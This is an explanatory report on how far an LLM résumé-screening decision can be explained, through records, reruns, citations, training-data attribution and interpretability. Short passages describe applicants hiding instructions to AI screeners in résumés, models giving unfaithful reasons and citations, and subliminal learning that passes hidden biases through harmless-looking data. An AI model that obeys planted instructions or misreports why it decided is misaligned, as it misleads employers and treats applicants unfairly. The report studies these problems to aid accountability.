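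When Phillips and colleagues wrote NIST's report in 2021, they knew of no system that could explain itself in a two-way conversation, with each side asking questions. Chatbots now do this routinely. An applicant could ask whether volunteering counted, and the chatbot could ask which of two volunteer jobs the applicant meant. This should make the explanation easier to understand, but it doesn't make it more accurate, because every reply is another self-explanation that could be unfaithful.

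### Training data and the applicant's file

Debevoise's data category includes both the applicant's file and the model's training data, but the file is much easier to explain. It is a few pages long. The firm can show the applicant the exact text that the model received, and the applicant can easily see if a job is missing. The training data is far too large for a person to read, the developer may not have disclosed it, and even the developer can't easily tell which parts affected the applicant's score.

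This makes the category misleading in comparisons. Debevoise expects to struggle with data explainability for the cover image because it doesn't know which training data the model relied on. But it credits the mortgage decision with data explainability by treating the borrower's own financial information as the relevant data. The cover image would also pass if the relevant data were its input, since Debevoise knows exactly what Diane typed. Under the stricter standard applied to the image, the mortgage underwriter would have had to list the past cases and training courses that shaped her judgement.

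The ICO avoids the problem by dividing its data explanation into two parts. Information about the training data is process-based, and information about the input for a specific decision is outcome-based. Someone could then ask about the input without waiting for information about the training data.

Even a perfect copy of the file shows the applicant only what information the model had. The text included the year of graduation, but that doesn't mean the year affected the score.

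### A reason can be false

A rationale is a claim about cause and effect. If the firm tells the applicant that too little management experience was the main reason for the 4, it needs evidence that the same résumé with more management experience would probably have scored higher.

Suppose the firm scores the original résumé 20 times, because the output varies, and gets an average of 4.1. Adding three years of managing a team raises the average to 4.2. Changing only the university's name in the original résumé raises it to 6.3. Management experience made almost no difference, so the reason given was wrong.

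In its résumé example, Debevoise asks the reader to suppose that the machine could name the two factors that weighed most heavily, then argues that this is about as much as one could reasonably expect from a person. It doesn't say where evidence of those factors would come from. Elsewhere in the post, it says that if you ask an LLM why it gave an output, the answer "almost certainly won't be accurate". That remark is mainly about the model's internal workings, and a model might report its main reasons more accurately than its mechanisms. But the argument still depends mostly on the supposition that the machine could name the main factors.

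In Freedman and Toni's experiments, models correctly named the attribute that mattered most in their decisions much more often than the 25% expected from a random choice among four. But a firm that passed on such answers unchecked would still often give applicants the wrong main reason.

Debevoise's scheme has a similar weakness when people make the decision. The post describes a law firm that offers a student a summer job. Each interviewer may give a different explanation, and the hiring committee may not agree on which factors were decisive. Debevoise concludes that the firm can't provide model explainability but can provide a rationale, which is that the student's intellect, communication skills and record impressed everyone. But Debevoise defines a rationale as the main drivers of a decision, and a committee that can't agree on what was decisive doesn't know the main drivers, only what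 the interviewers liked. The firm may have turned down other students with the same qualities, and a list of those qualities wouldn't explain why.

### What a complete record can leave out

Process explanations are the easiest to give, and a firm might be tempted to offer one instead of a reason. For example, it might send the applicant this record. The résumé arrived at 9:02. Software extracted the text, which is attached in full. The named version of the model received the text with the attached instructions and returned a score of 4. The cut-off was 6, so the system sent a rejection at 9:03, and no person read the file.

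Every statement in the record is true, and the applicant learns a lot from it. The text may show that a job is missing, and the last sentence may be grounds for a complaint. But the record doesn't explain why the model returned a 4 and not a 7. A record of a human decision wouldn't explain the score either if it stated only that a recruiter opened the file at 9:02 and wrote down a 4.

The UK's draft guidance on automated decisions has the same difficulty. The ICO recommends a system that can produce an audit trail of the key decision points, or of the factors considered at each. In a conventional program, those points are lines of code, such as a check for at least three years of experience. The firm's system has such points only outside the model, for example where it compares the score with the cut-off. The firm can log that step, but it would have to run tests to find the factors behind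 the score of 4.

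## What can be explained about the process behind a decision?

A firm can explain nearly everything that happened around the model if it keeps records when the decision is made. Reconstructing a decision later is much harder because prompts change, providers replace models, and the same résumé may get a different score on a second run.

### What the firm has to record

| Item | What an investigator could establish from it |
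|---|---|
| Exact model version | Whether every applicant got the same model, and whether that version had known faults |
| System prompt (standing instructions that come before each résumé) | Whether the firm or its vendor told the model to favour or ignore something |
| Scoring instructions and cut-off | What a 4 was supposed to mean, and whether everyone needed a 6 |
| The file as the model received it | Whether a job went missing when software extracted the text |
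| Retrieved documents (texts that software looked up and added) | Whether the model saw an outdated job description, or notes about somebody else |
| Sampling settings | How much chance could have affected the score |
| Full output | Whether the model really returned a 4, or other software copied the score wrongly |
| The reviewer and any change the reviewer made | Whether a person looked at the file, and whether that made any difference |

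It's easy to lose track of which model version made a decision. In its main experiments, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) requested "jev-latest", an alias for the newest version of a model called Jev, and didn't log which version answered. A separate test on the same day did log it, and all 2,250 requests went to version 1.13.0, so the main experiments probably used that version too. A firm that notices such a gap a year later can't go back and run a same-day test.

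The applicant's PDF can't replace the text the model received, because some applicants hide instructions to AI screeners in their résumés, and a recruiter looking at the PDF may not see them. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested such instructions on four LLMs. The instructions worked about 96% of the time with the weakest protection, but less than 6% when the prompt clearly separated the résumé from the firm's own rules.

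### Why a second run can give a different score

An investigator might try to check the record by scoring the résumé again. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had two OpenAI models score 572 CVs seven times with identical instructions. They used the average of the seven scores to find the top five candidates in each pool. A single run left out an average of 18.3% of these candidates with GPT-6.1 Sol and 29.6% with GPT-6 Luna, partly because of ties for fifth place. Verdicts of "fit" or "not fit" were steadier, with 1.7% and 5.6% differing from a CV's most common verdict. These verdicts are closer to the firm's situation because it uses a fixed cut-off. At the same rates, a single run on 1,000 applicants would still produce about 17 verdicts that differ from the most common one with Sol, or 56 with Luna.

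Random sampling is the obvious cause of differing outputs, and setting the model's "temperature" to 0 turns it off, though outputs can still differ. The firm may also be unable to change the temperature, because the models Ul Haq and colleagues tested accept only the default when reasoning is on.

The reason is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. It adds 0.4 to 100, gets 100.4 and rounds it to 100. It adds another 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8. Adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

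Servers process requests from many users in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software may split up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the applicant's score can depend on how many other people were using the service at 9:02, although the content of their requests makes no difference. The effect is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks first, and with it the rest of the output.

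Horace He demonstrated this in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When he replaced the relevant software with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

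The differences can be larger when a model grades a long text. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports an experiment in which DeepSeek-V3.2 gave each of 60 essays a mark out of 20 six times, at temperature 0 and through two providers. Only about 10% of the essays received the same mark in every run.

Besides batch size, variation can come from stored calculations, which servers often reuse from earlier requests to save time. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes how this reuse can change the result even for a request that the server processes alone. Two widely used server programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes meant to be reproducible. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, found that these modes worked in most of their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, but every mode produced some mismatches on Google's Gemma 3 4B. They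 designed their own system together with a formal proof that it is reproducible, and its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

Providers can make a model's outputs reproducible, but few have a reason to accept the loss of speed. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 had to be reproducible, the rate fell to about 415, because the whole batch had to use a slower method.

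Providers also update their models and retire old versions, which customers then can't rerun. A firm that downloads an open model can avoid this by keeping its own copy. For everyone else, the saved output is the only evidence of what the model returned. If a single rerun gives a 5, that doesn't prove that someone falsified the original 4. But if twenty reruns give only 3s, 4s and 5s, chance is probably not why the applicant didn't get an interview.

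### Applying the same rule to everyone

Good records can also show whether the firm treated applicants alike. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) call this procedural regularity in *Accountable Algorithms*. It means an organisation used the same procedure for everyone and didn't design it to disadvantage a particular person. They show that an organisation can prove this without publishing the procedure.

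Before applications open, the firm puts its prompt, model version and cut-off into a file and computes a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if even one letter of the file changes. It publishes the hash and keeps the file secret. If an applicant later complains, an auditor can hash the file again and compare the two hashes. A match shows that the firm fixed its rule before it knew who would apply. The auditor can then check the log to see whether the firm used that rule for each résumé. Kroll and colleagues also describe zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique that would let the firm prove that the secret rule produced a given result without showing the rule even to the auditor.

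This would expose a manager who secretly changed the prompt to help a nephew, as well as exceptions, if the firm logs them properly. Roy and colleagues recommend recording an exception separately from the assessment of the candidate. If a manager waives the degree requirement, the log should show the waiver and not suggest that the applicant has a degree.

Procedural regularity doesn't show that the rule is good. A firm that rejects everyone over 50 passes the test if it does so consistently. The test is also weaker for an LLM than for a decision tree. A committed decision tree contains the whole rule, while a prompt that asks for "a score from 1 to 10 for suitability" leaves the model's parameters to determine what counts as suitable. A firm with its own copy of the model can include the parameters in the hash, but a firm that rents access has to trust the provider.

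The same rule can also produce different results for equally good applicants. Roy and colleagues had models choose the better of two résumés, and all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second. Two of the models picked it less than half the time when it came first. A firm that compares applicants this way should also record the order in which the résumés were presented.

### Explaining the choice of model

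Design explainability requires the firm to say why it used this model for this job. Some of the information comes from the developer's system card, a document that accompanies a new model. It typically describes the model's intended uses, the tests of its abilities and safety, and its known weaknesses, but it usually describes the training data only in broad terms. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, the model behind Debevoise's cover image, gives October 2023 as the end date of the training data and lists general types of source, such as web pages and licensed material. A reader can't tell from it whether a particular document was in the training data.

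A system card also doesn't show how well the model will score résumés with the firm's own prompt and cut-off. Roy and colleagues argue that organisations should test the whole configured system. They had each of four models score résumés from 0 to 100 and separately decide whether to shortlist them. The cut-off that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73. If the firm switched models but kept its cut-off, it could therefore change who gets an interview.

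They also found a good reason to ask for scores. When they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the average score MiniMax-M3 gave it fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the résumé every time when asked for a yes or no. A firm that ran a similar pilot on its own vacancies could justify its choice much better than one that cited a system card.

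### Agents that take many steps

All of this assumes that the firm sends the model one request per résumé. The firm could instead use an agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as web search. The agent might look up the applicant's former employers, open several pages, take notes and use another model to check a certificate before it outputs a 4.

Suppose the agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and résumé, and each of its 30 steps adds 1,000. The log for one applicant is then 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words, and the logs for 500 applicants total 12 million words. Nobody will read all the logs, and an investigator who reads one still has to work out which of the 30 steps mattered. For example, the agent may have confused the applicant with someone of the same name at step 7, and every later step relied on that mistake.

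Reruns are also less useful. If each step has a 2% chance of going differently the second time, the chance that at least one of 30 steps does is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. The firm can fix the seed, the number that determines the random draws, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this doesn't remove variation caused by the server. Fixing the seed also doesn't restore web pages that have changed, so the firm has to save a copy of each page the agent retrieves. If the agent keeps notes from one applicant to the next, the investigator also needs to know which applicants it handled earlier.

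### Whether human review changes anything

Now suppose that a recruiter looks at each score before the firm sends a rejection. Debevoise's résumé tool similarly gives only a "preliminary score". Job applicants care a great deal about human involvement. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between hiring processes. Human involvement made a process more attractive by about as much as cutting its error rate from 30% to 10%. But if the recruiter approves whatever the model suggests, telling applicants that a recruiter reviewed their score explains very little.

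In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the US screened résumés. For each job, they had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Two were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Participants therefore had to pick more from one group than the other. Without AI advice, they picked mostly white candidates for high-status jobs 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when simulated AI advice recommended only the white candidates, and fell to 9% when the advice recommended only the others. With a milder bias, based on how real models rank résumés, the advice favoured white candidates about 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time. Even people who called the advice poor were sometimes strongly influenced by it.

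The experiment shows that reviewers can pass on a bias that isn't visible in any single case, which is the kind a firm might most want human review to stop. It doesn't show whether they would catch an obvious mistake, because the four main candidates were equally good and the AI never recommended the unsuitable candidate. The participants also came from an online panel and weren't choosing real colleagues.

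Evidence from professional recruiters is more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. The AI's recommendations alone were the least fair to men and women, recruiters searching on their own did better, and recruiters who looked at the recommendations before searching themselves did best. The recruiters decided when to use the AI, so the jobs in each group may have differed. Unlike a recruiter who spends a few seconds checking a score of 4, they also did a lot of independent work, viewing about 106 CVs per job on average, with names, photos and gender hidden.

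How often people agree with an AI isn't enough to determine how much it influenced their decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, cites a trial in which judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and other studies in which they often overrode such tools. A judge who agrees with the tool in 70% of cases might have made most of the same decisions without it. Overriding a tool doesn't always improve decisions, either. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service firms in which more frequent exceptions by managers were associated with worse hires on average.

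The firm could learn more by having recruiters score a sample of résumés before they see the model's scores. It should also log how long each review takes and what the recruiter changes. If a recruiter approved 998 of 1,000 scores and typically spent six seconds on each, the firm should describe those decisions as automated.

### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will make some of these records compulsory. It classifies AI systems for recruitment as high-risk, and Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider of the system and the firm using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

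These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. Cooley reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July. According to Leaseurope, a trade association, the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which would include the résumé scorer, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

The Act is also vague about what a hiring system must log. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, Article 12 lists what the log must at least contain, including who verified each result. For hiring, it only requires logging events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, and it doesn't mention the prompt, the model version or the reviewer's changes. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. An applicant who complains after eight months could find that the firm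 has already deleted the log, which this minimum allows.

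## What can be explained about the data behind a decision?

A firm can test which parts of the text it gave the model affected the output. The training data is much harder to connect to a decision, and even researchers who have all of it can only roughly estimate which examples contributed.

### Retrieved documents and citations

The résumé may be only part of what the model receives. Suppose the firm wants each score to reflect its hiring policy, which is 200 pages long. Software splits the policy into short passages. When a résumé arrives, the software searches for the passages that best match the résumé and the job, numbers the top five, and pastes them into the prompt. The prompt also includes an instruction to end every sentence with the number of the passage that supports it. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, and chatbots that search the web do much the same with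 web pages.

Like a chain of thought, a citation is text the model generates, not a record of what it used. Suppose the model writes that the job requires five years of experience and cites passage 3. The passage may not contain that requirement, or it may contain it, but the model would have written the same sentence without it, based on what it learned in training about similar jobs, and then attached a passage that fitted. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on the source. They found that up to 57% of citations were not faithful.

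Khan and Bhuyan (2026) give an example in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of the answer into another of the five passages, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% to 15% of citations moved in this way, compared with 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model with extra training in finding correct answers did no better.

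A citation that moves shows that matching words can be enough for the model to cite a passage. It doesn't prove that the original citation was unfaithful, since the model may have relied on the Ledger passage the first time.

Citations also leave out some of what the model was given. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined chat histories donated by 613 users and found that ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the search results it retrieved and Claude cited 19.9%. Any of the uncited pages could still have affected the answer.

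### How often citations support the claims

Correctness is easier to measure than faithfulness, because anyone can compare a claim with the page it cites. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research questions on the web and write reports. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, and more research lowered that share. When the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

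These figures may be too harsh. Another LLM judged the claims and failed any it was uncertain about. If several sentences came before a citation, the software also treated the citation as meant to support all of them.

Other measurements are more favourable. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) split the AI summaries in Google's search results into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The paper itself found that models fabricated between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited, a problem the benchmark did not cover.

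AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the assistants' answers about news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) found significant problems of some kind in 76% of answers from Google's Gemini, more than twice the rate of the other assistants.

The tests cover different tasks and count errors differently, so they don't give a single error rate, and newer models may do better. But unsupported claims are common enough in every test that the firm should check a cited passage before sending it to the applicant as a reason.

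### Testing which passages mattered

It's possible to ignore the model's citations and test what its output depended on. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, start with a response the model has already given. They delete a random selection of the sentences the model received, typically about half, and calculate how probable the same response is with only the remaining sentences. They repeat this with other random selections and fit an equation to the results:

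log-odds of the response = b + w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + …

Each s is 1 if that sentence was present and 0 if it was not. The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). It suits a linear equation better than p because it has no upper or lower limit. If a sentence has a large weight w, the response becomes much less probable without it. Most responses depend on only a few sentences, so the fitting method pushes most weights to zero. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 random selections were enough.

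Unlike a citation, a weight is easy to check. If a sentence with a large weight mattered, deleting it should make the response much less probable. Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran such checks on question answering and summarisation with two small models, and found the method effective. With 32 selections, the method takes about 32 times as much computation as the original response. The firm also needs the probability of a particular response, which not every provider makes available.

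ContextCite can also expose a misreading. If the policy lists five years of experience as "preferred" and the model writes that it is "required", no passage supports the statement, but ContextCite should still give a large weight to the sentence that the model misread.

The equation can be wrong when sentences overlap. Suppose the policy states the five-year rule twice, and one statement is enough for the model to give the same response. Deleting either sentence alone doesn't change the response's probability. But each sentence matters in the random selections that leave out the other, so both get a positive weight, and the equation wrongly predicts that deleting one would make the response less probable.

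A chain of thought creates another difficulty. To trace only the final score, ContextCite keeps everything the model wrote before it. If the chain of thought already mentions the five-year rule, deleting the rule from the policy may hardly affect the 4, because the model can still read it in its own text. The firm would have to trace that earlier statement as well. (It can apply the same idea to the résumé, by removing facts to see whether the score changes.)

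### Why a model can't look up its training data

When the model scores a résumé, it has only its parameters and the text in the prompt. A recruiter who remembers a similar applicant can look up that person's file, but the model cannot look up its training documents unless software retrieves them.

Each training document leaves its mark only through the small shifts it causes in the parameters. These shifts are meant to lower the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct tokens a low probability. In the simplest version, every parameter changes as follows:

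change in parameter = −(learning rate) × (gradient)

A parameter's gradient is the rate at which the loss would rise if the parameter increased. Training multiplies the gradient by a learning rate, which keeps each change small. With a gradient of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.0001, the parameter falls by 0.00005. The next batch of documents changes the same parameter again. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 for each parameter, so no parameter corresponds to a particular document.

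Models memorise some passages word for word, but even memorisation can depend on the rest of the training data. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding one person's details to the data increased a model's memorisation of other people's details about 7.5-fold.

Training-data attribution means trying to estimate which training examples contributed to an output. One approach searches the training data for text that matches the output, and another estimates how each example affected the model's parameters.

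### Word-for-word matches

*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches a model's entire training data for phrases from the model's output. It works for the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2, which publishes their training data. For each word of a response, the tool finds the longest run of text that starts there and also occurs in the data. It then discards runs that lie inside longer ones and shows the documents that contain the rest.

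The search is fast because it uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the order is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". All the places where a phrase occurs are next to each other in the list, so a computer can find them by repeatedly halving it. A list of 4 trillion positions takes about 42 halvings. Once the index has been built and stored, OLMoTrace takes 4.5 seconds on average for a response of about 450 tokens.

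Matches need no validation, since a phrase either occurs in the data or doesn't. But a match doesn't establish that the model learned the phrase from that document, or that the document affected the decision. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgements. About 86% of the matching text was in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only 1% in the decision itself. The decision's small share is expected, because decisions are much shorter than reasoning. The résumé decision would also be too short to trace usefully, because a search for "4" would find an enormous number of useless matches.

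The tool can also miss a real source if the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. On longer snippets, the tool often failed to rank the true source first because each new name broke up the match.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the loss on an output would change if a training example had been given slightly more weight. It can therefore detect the effect of a document that has no wording in common with the output. The formula is

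I(z, y) = −∇L(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where z is the training example, y is the output and L is the loss. It is easiest to read from right to left.

- ∇L(z), the gradient on the example, lists how much the loss on the example would rise if each parameter increased slightly. It shows which way the example pushes the parameters.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, a table of how the gradient for each parameter changes as every parameter changes. It converts the push into a movement. If the loss rises steeply on both sides of the current value, a push moves the parameter only a little. If the loss is nearly flat, the same push moves it further.
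- ∇L(y), the gradient on the output, converts that movement into a change in the loss on the output. (The raised T only means that the list is laid out as a row, so that the multiplication works.)
- The minus sign is there because training moves parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

Barez and colleagues derive the formula from the end of training, when the loss gradients from all the examples should sum to zero. If one example z gets a small extra weight ε, the parameters move by −ε × H⁻¹∇L(z) before the gradients sum to zero again. Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the loss on the output gives the change in the output's loss.

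Suppose a model has a single parameter. The gradient is 0.8 on a training example and 0.5 on the output, and the Hessian is 4. The influence is −0.5 × ¼ × 0.8 = −0.1. An extra weight of 0.01 on the example would lower the loss on the output by about 0.001, which makes the output slightly more probable. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the minus sign because it estimates the effect of giving the example less weight. In that version, a positive score means the example supported the output.

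The Hessian is the main computational obstacle. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it has 64 billion billion entries. A common approximation, K-FAC, treats each layer separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with two much smaller tables. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, this reduces the entries from about 281 trillion to 34 million. K-FAC still requires computing a gradient for every training example scored, so Sindlinger and colleagues scored samples of about 5 million sentences instead of all the training data.

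An alternative called TracIn needs less computation. It avoids the Hessian by multiplying the two gradients at several points saved during training and adding up the results. A more direct alternative, called datamodels, applies the same idea as ContextCite to training. It trains many models on random subsets of the data and fits a linear equation to their outputs, which takes far too much computation for a large LLM.

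### Do influence scores find the right examples?

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of LLMs. Barez and colleagues describe a common correction that avoids this assumption but changes what the score means. The corrected score estimates how the finished model would change if the example got more weight while the model's parameters and its predictions on other data stayed close to what they were. This isn't the same as what the model would have done if it had never been trained on the example.

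The most direct way to test whether particular training examples influenced a model's behaviour is to remove them, retrain the model and see whether its behaviour changes. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, this kind of test took about 5,700 hours of graphics processor time, even though the models were small.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on the full training data and another after removing all sentences with a particular property, such as containing "himself" or "herself". For cases that only the first model got right, they checked whether the removed sentences received high influence scores. On average the highest-scoring examples were relevant, but many lacked the property itself, and the results varied with the property, model size and approximation.

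Facts seem to be particularly difficult to trace to training data. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of larger models in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. In another study, a simple keyword search was better than influence scores at finding texts that stated a fact. The scores may still be right, because a text can state a fact without being the one the model learned it from, and a model may need other texts to learn how to answer the question at all.

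Even an accurate list of influential training examples may not explain a decision well. Barez and colleagues describe a model that translated a short story about playing frisbee with a dog from English into Chinese. One of the most influential training examples was a bilingual text about a pop singer's career, which presumably helped because it was also a translation. Similarly, the list for the applicant's score of 4 might consist of film reviews with marks out of ten.

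Scores for single examples also don't measure the combined effect of a group. If the training data contained 10,000 articles praising the same universities, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, but removing all of them might change the applicant's score. The firm probably couldn't calculate scores for training examples anyway, because it would need both the model's parameters and the training data.

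### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Someone could read every training example and still miss the cause of a model's behaviour. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with an effect they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a properly formatted list, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples.) For several animals, the student named the teacher's favourite much more often than a control student trained on numbers from an ordinary copy of the model.

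They also tried the experiment with politicians. One student mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But some students became less likely to name the teacher's animal, and one of the three models they tested, Ministral 8B, was almost unaffected. A statistical classifier trained to tell a teacher's lists of numbers from ordinary ones could barely do so, scoring 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

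Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a student can pick up its teacher's preference even if the two don't start from the same model, though starting from the same one makes a great difference. Cloud and colleagues had thought it was necessary. With two copies of the same small model, 97% of students had a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student did. With models that differed in their starting parameters and the order of their training data, 19% did, and the increase was usually tiny. Tang and colleagues also found a trace of the preference in the data, since in some models much of it survived when they kept only how often each number occurred and randomised everything else.

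The method of fine-tuning matters too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that takes less computation and restricts how the parameters can change. In its experiments, the effect disappeared with unrestricted fine-tuning of all the parameters, and usually weakened when the test used different standing instructions from the training. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the effect is only an artefact of LoRA, because restricting the changes in other ways also strengthened it. With the tightest form of LoRA, a student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% after unrestricted fine-tuning on the same data. Unrestricted fine-tuning could also pass on the preference, but needed far more data. Tang and colleagues also observed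 this in a very small model.

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that an instruction such as "you love owls" shifts the teacher's activations in a certain direction, and that training the student on the teacher's outputs produces the same shift in the student. Part of that direction is specific to the model, which would explain why the effect is weaker when the teacher and student are different models.

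Skills can spread in this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a more skilled teacher's answers to ordinary instructions. A student based on a different model did not improve.

Suppose the vendor of the résumé scorer fine-tuned it on text from another copy of the same model, and that copy favoured certain universities. The scorer might pick up the preference even if the text never mentioned a university. It's unclear how easily a hiring bias would spread this way, since most of the experiments involve simple preferences. An auditor who read the text would find nothing wrong with it. Even if an influence function correctly identified a list of numbers as the cause, the auditor couldn't tell why.

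### What developers must disclose about training data

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market must comply by 2 August 2027. Developers must use the European Commission's template to report the amount of data in broad ranges, name large public datasets, and describe other sources such as licensed, user and synthetic data. For text collected from the web, they must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, though small companies may list fewer.

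California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when the data was collected, and whether it includes copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. The law also covers developers who substantially modify a system, for example by fine-tuning it, so it may apply to the vendor as well as to the company that built the original model.

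These summaries can help a publisher find out whether a developer used its website, or help a researcher notice that a model was trained on little text in a certain language. But neither law requires the developer to connect any of the data to a particular output. The summary is the same for an applicant who scored 9 and the one who scored 4, so it can't explain why their scores differed.

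## How much of a model's inner workings can researchers explain?

Researchers can explain parts of what happens inside an LLM. For some short prompts, they have confirmed their explanations by changing the model's activations and checking that the output changed as expected. Nobody has yet explained a whole decision as complicated as scoring a résumé.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites one of the model's activations as a combination of a few features. It is meant to undo superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. The input is the list of numbers for one token at one layer, say 4,096 of them. The first half of the autoencoder converts this into a much longer list, with one value for each possible feature, and the second half uses the feature values to rebuild the original list. In a common version, training minimises

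(error in the rebuilt list) + λ × (sum of the feature values)

The second term penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. After successful training, nearly all feature values for any one token are zero.

In the earlier example of a network with two dimensions, a résumé with a forklift licence and published poetry produced the stored numbers (0.5, 0.87). An ideal sparse autoencoder would learn the three directions from many such activations and return 1 for the licence, 1 for poetry and 0 for diving. It still couldn't distinguish a résumé with all three from one with none, because the network stores both as (0, 0).

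The features come without names, so a person or another LLM has to look at the texts on which a feature is most active and write a label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes this process and points out that a label can predict a feature's activity well and still be wrong, because it may describe something that only tends to occur alongside the real cause. A feature labelled "management experience" might really respond to long job titles.

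An intervention is a better check. Researchers set the feature to zero while the original model processes the résumé, and see whether the score changes as they would expect from the label. If the score doesn't change, the model may have represented the applicant's management experience without using it.

Sparse autoencoders also have technical faults. Barez and colleagues list features that never become active, features that duplicate each other, and features that split into several narrower ones. Two autoencoders trained from different random starting points can produce different features, which makes it doubtful that either set consists of the model's own basic concepts.

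### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't show how the model got from the résumé to the score. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced such steps in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using attribution graphs. They proceeded as follows:

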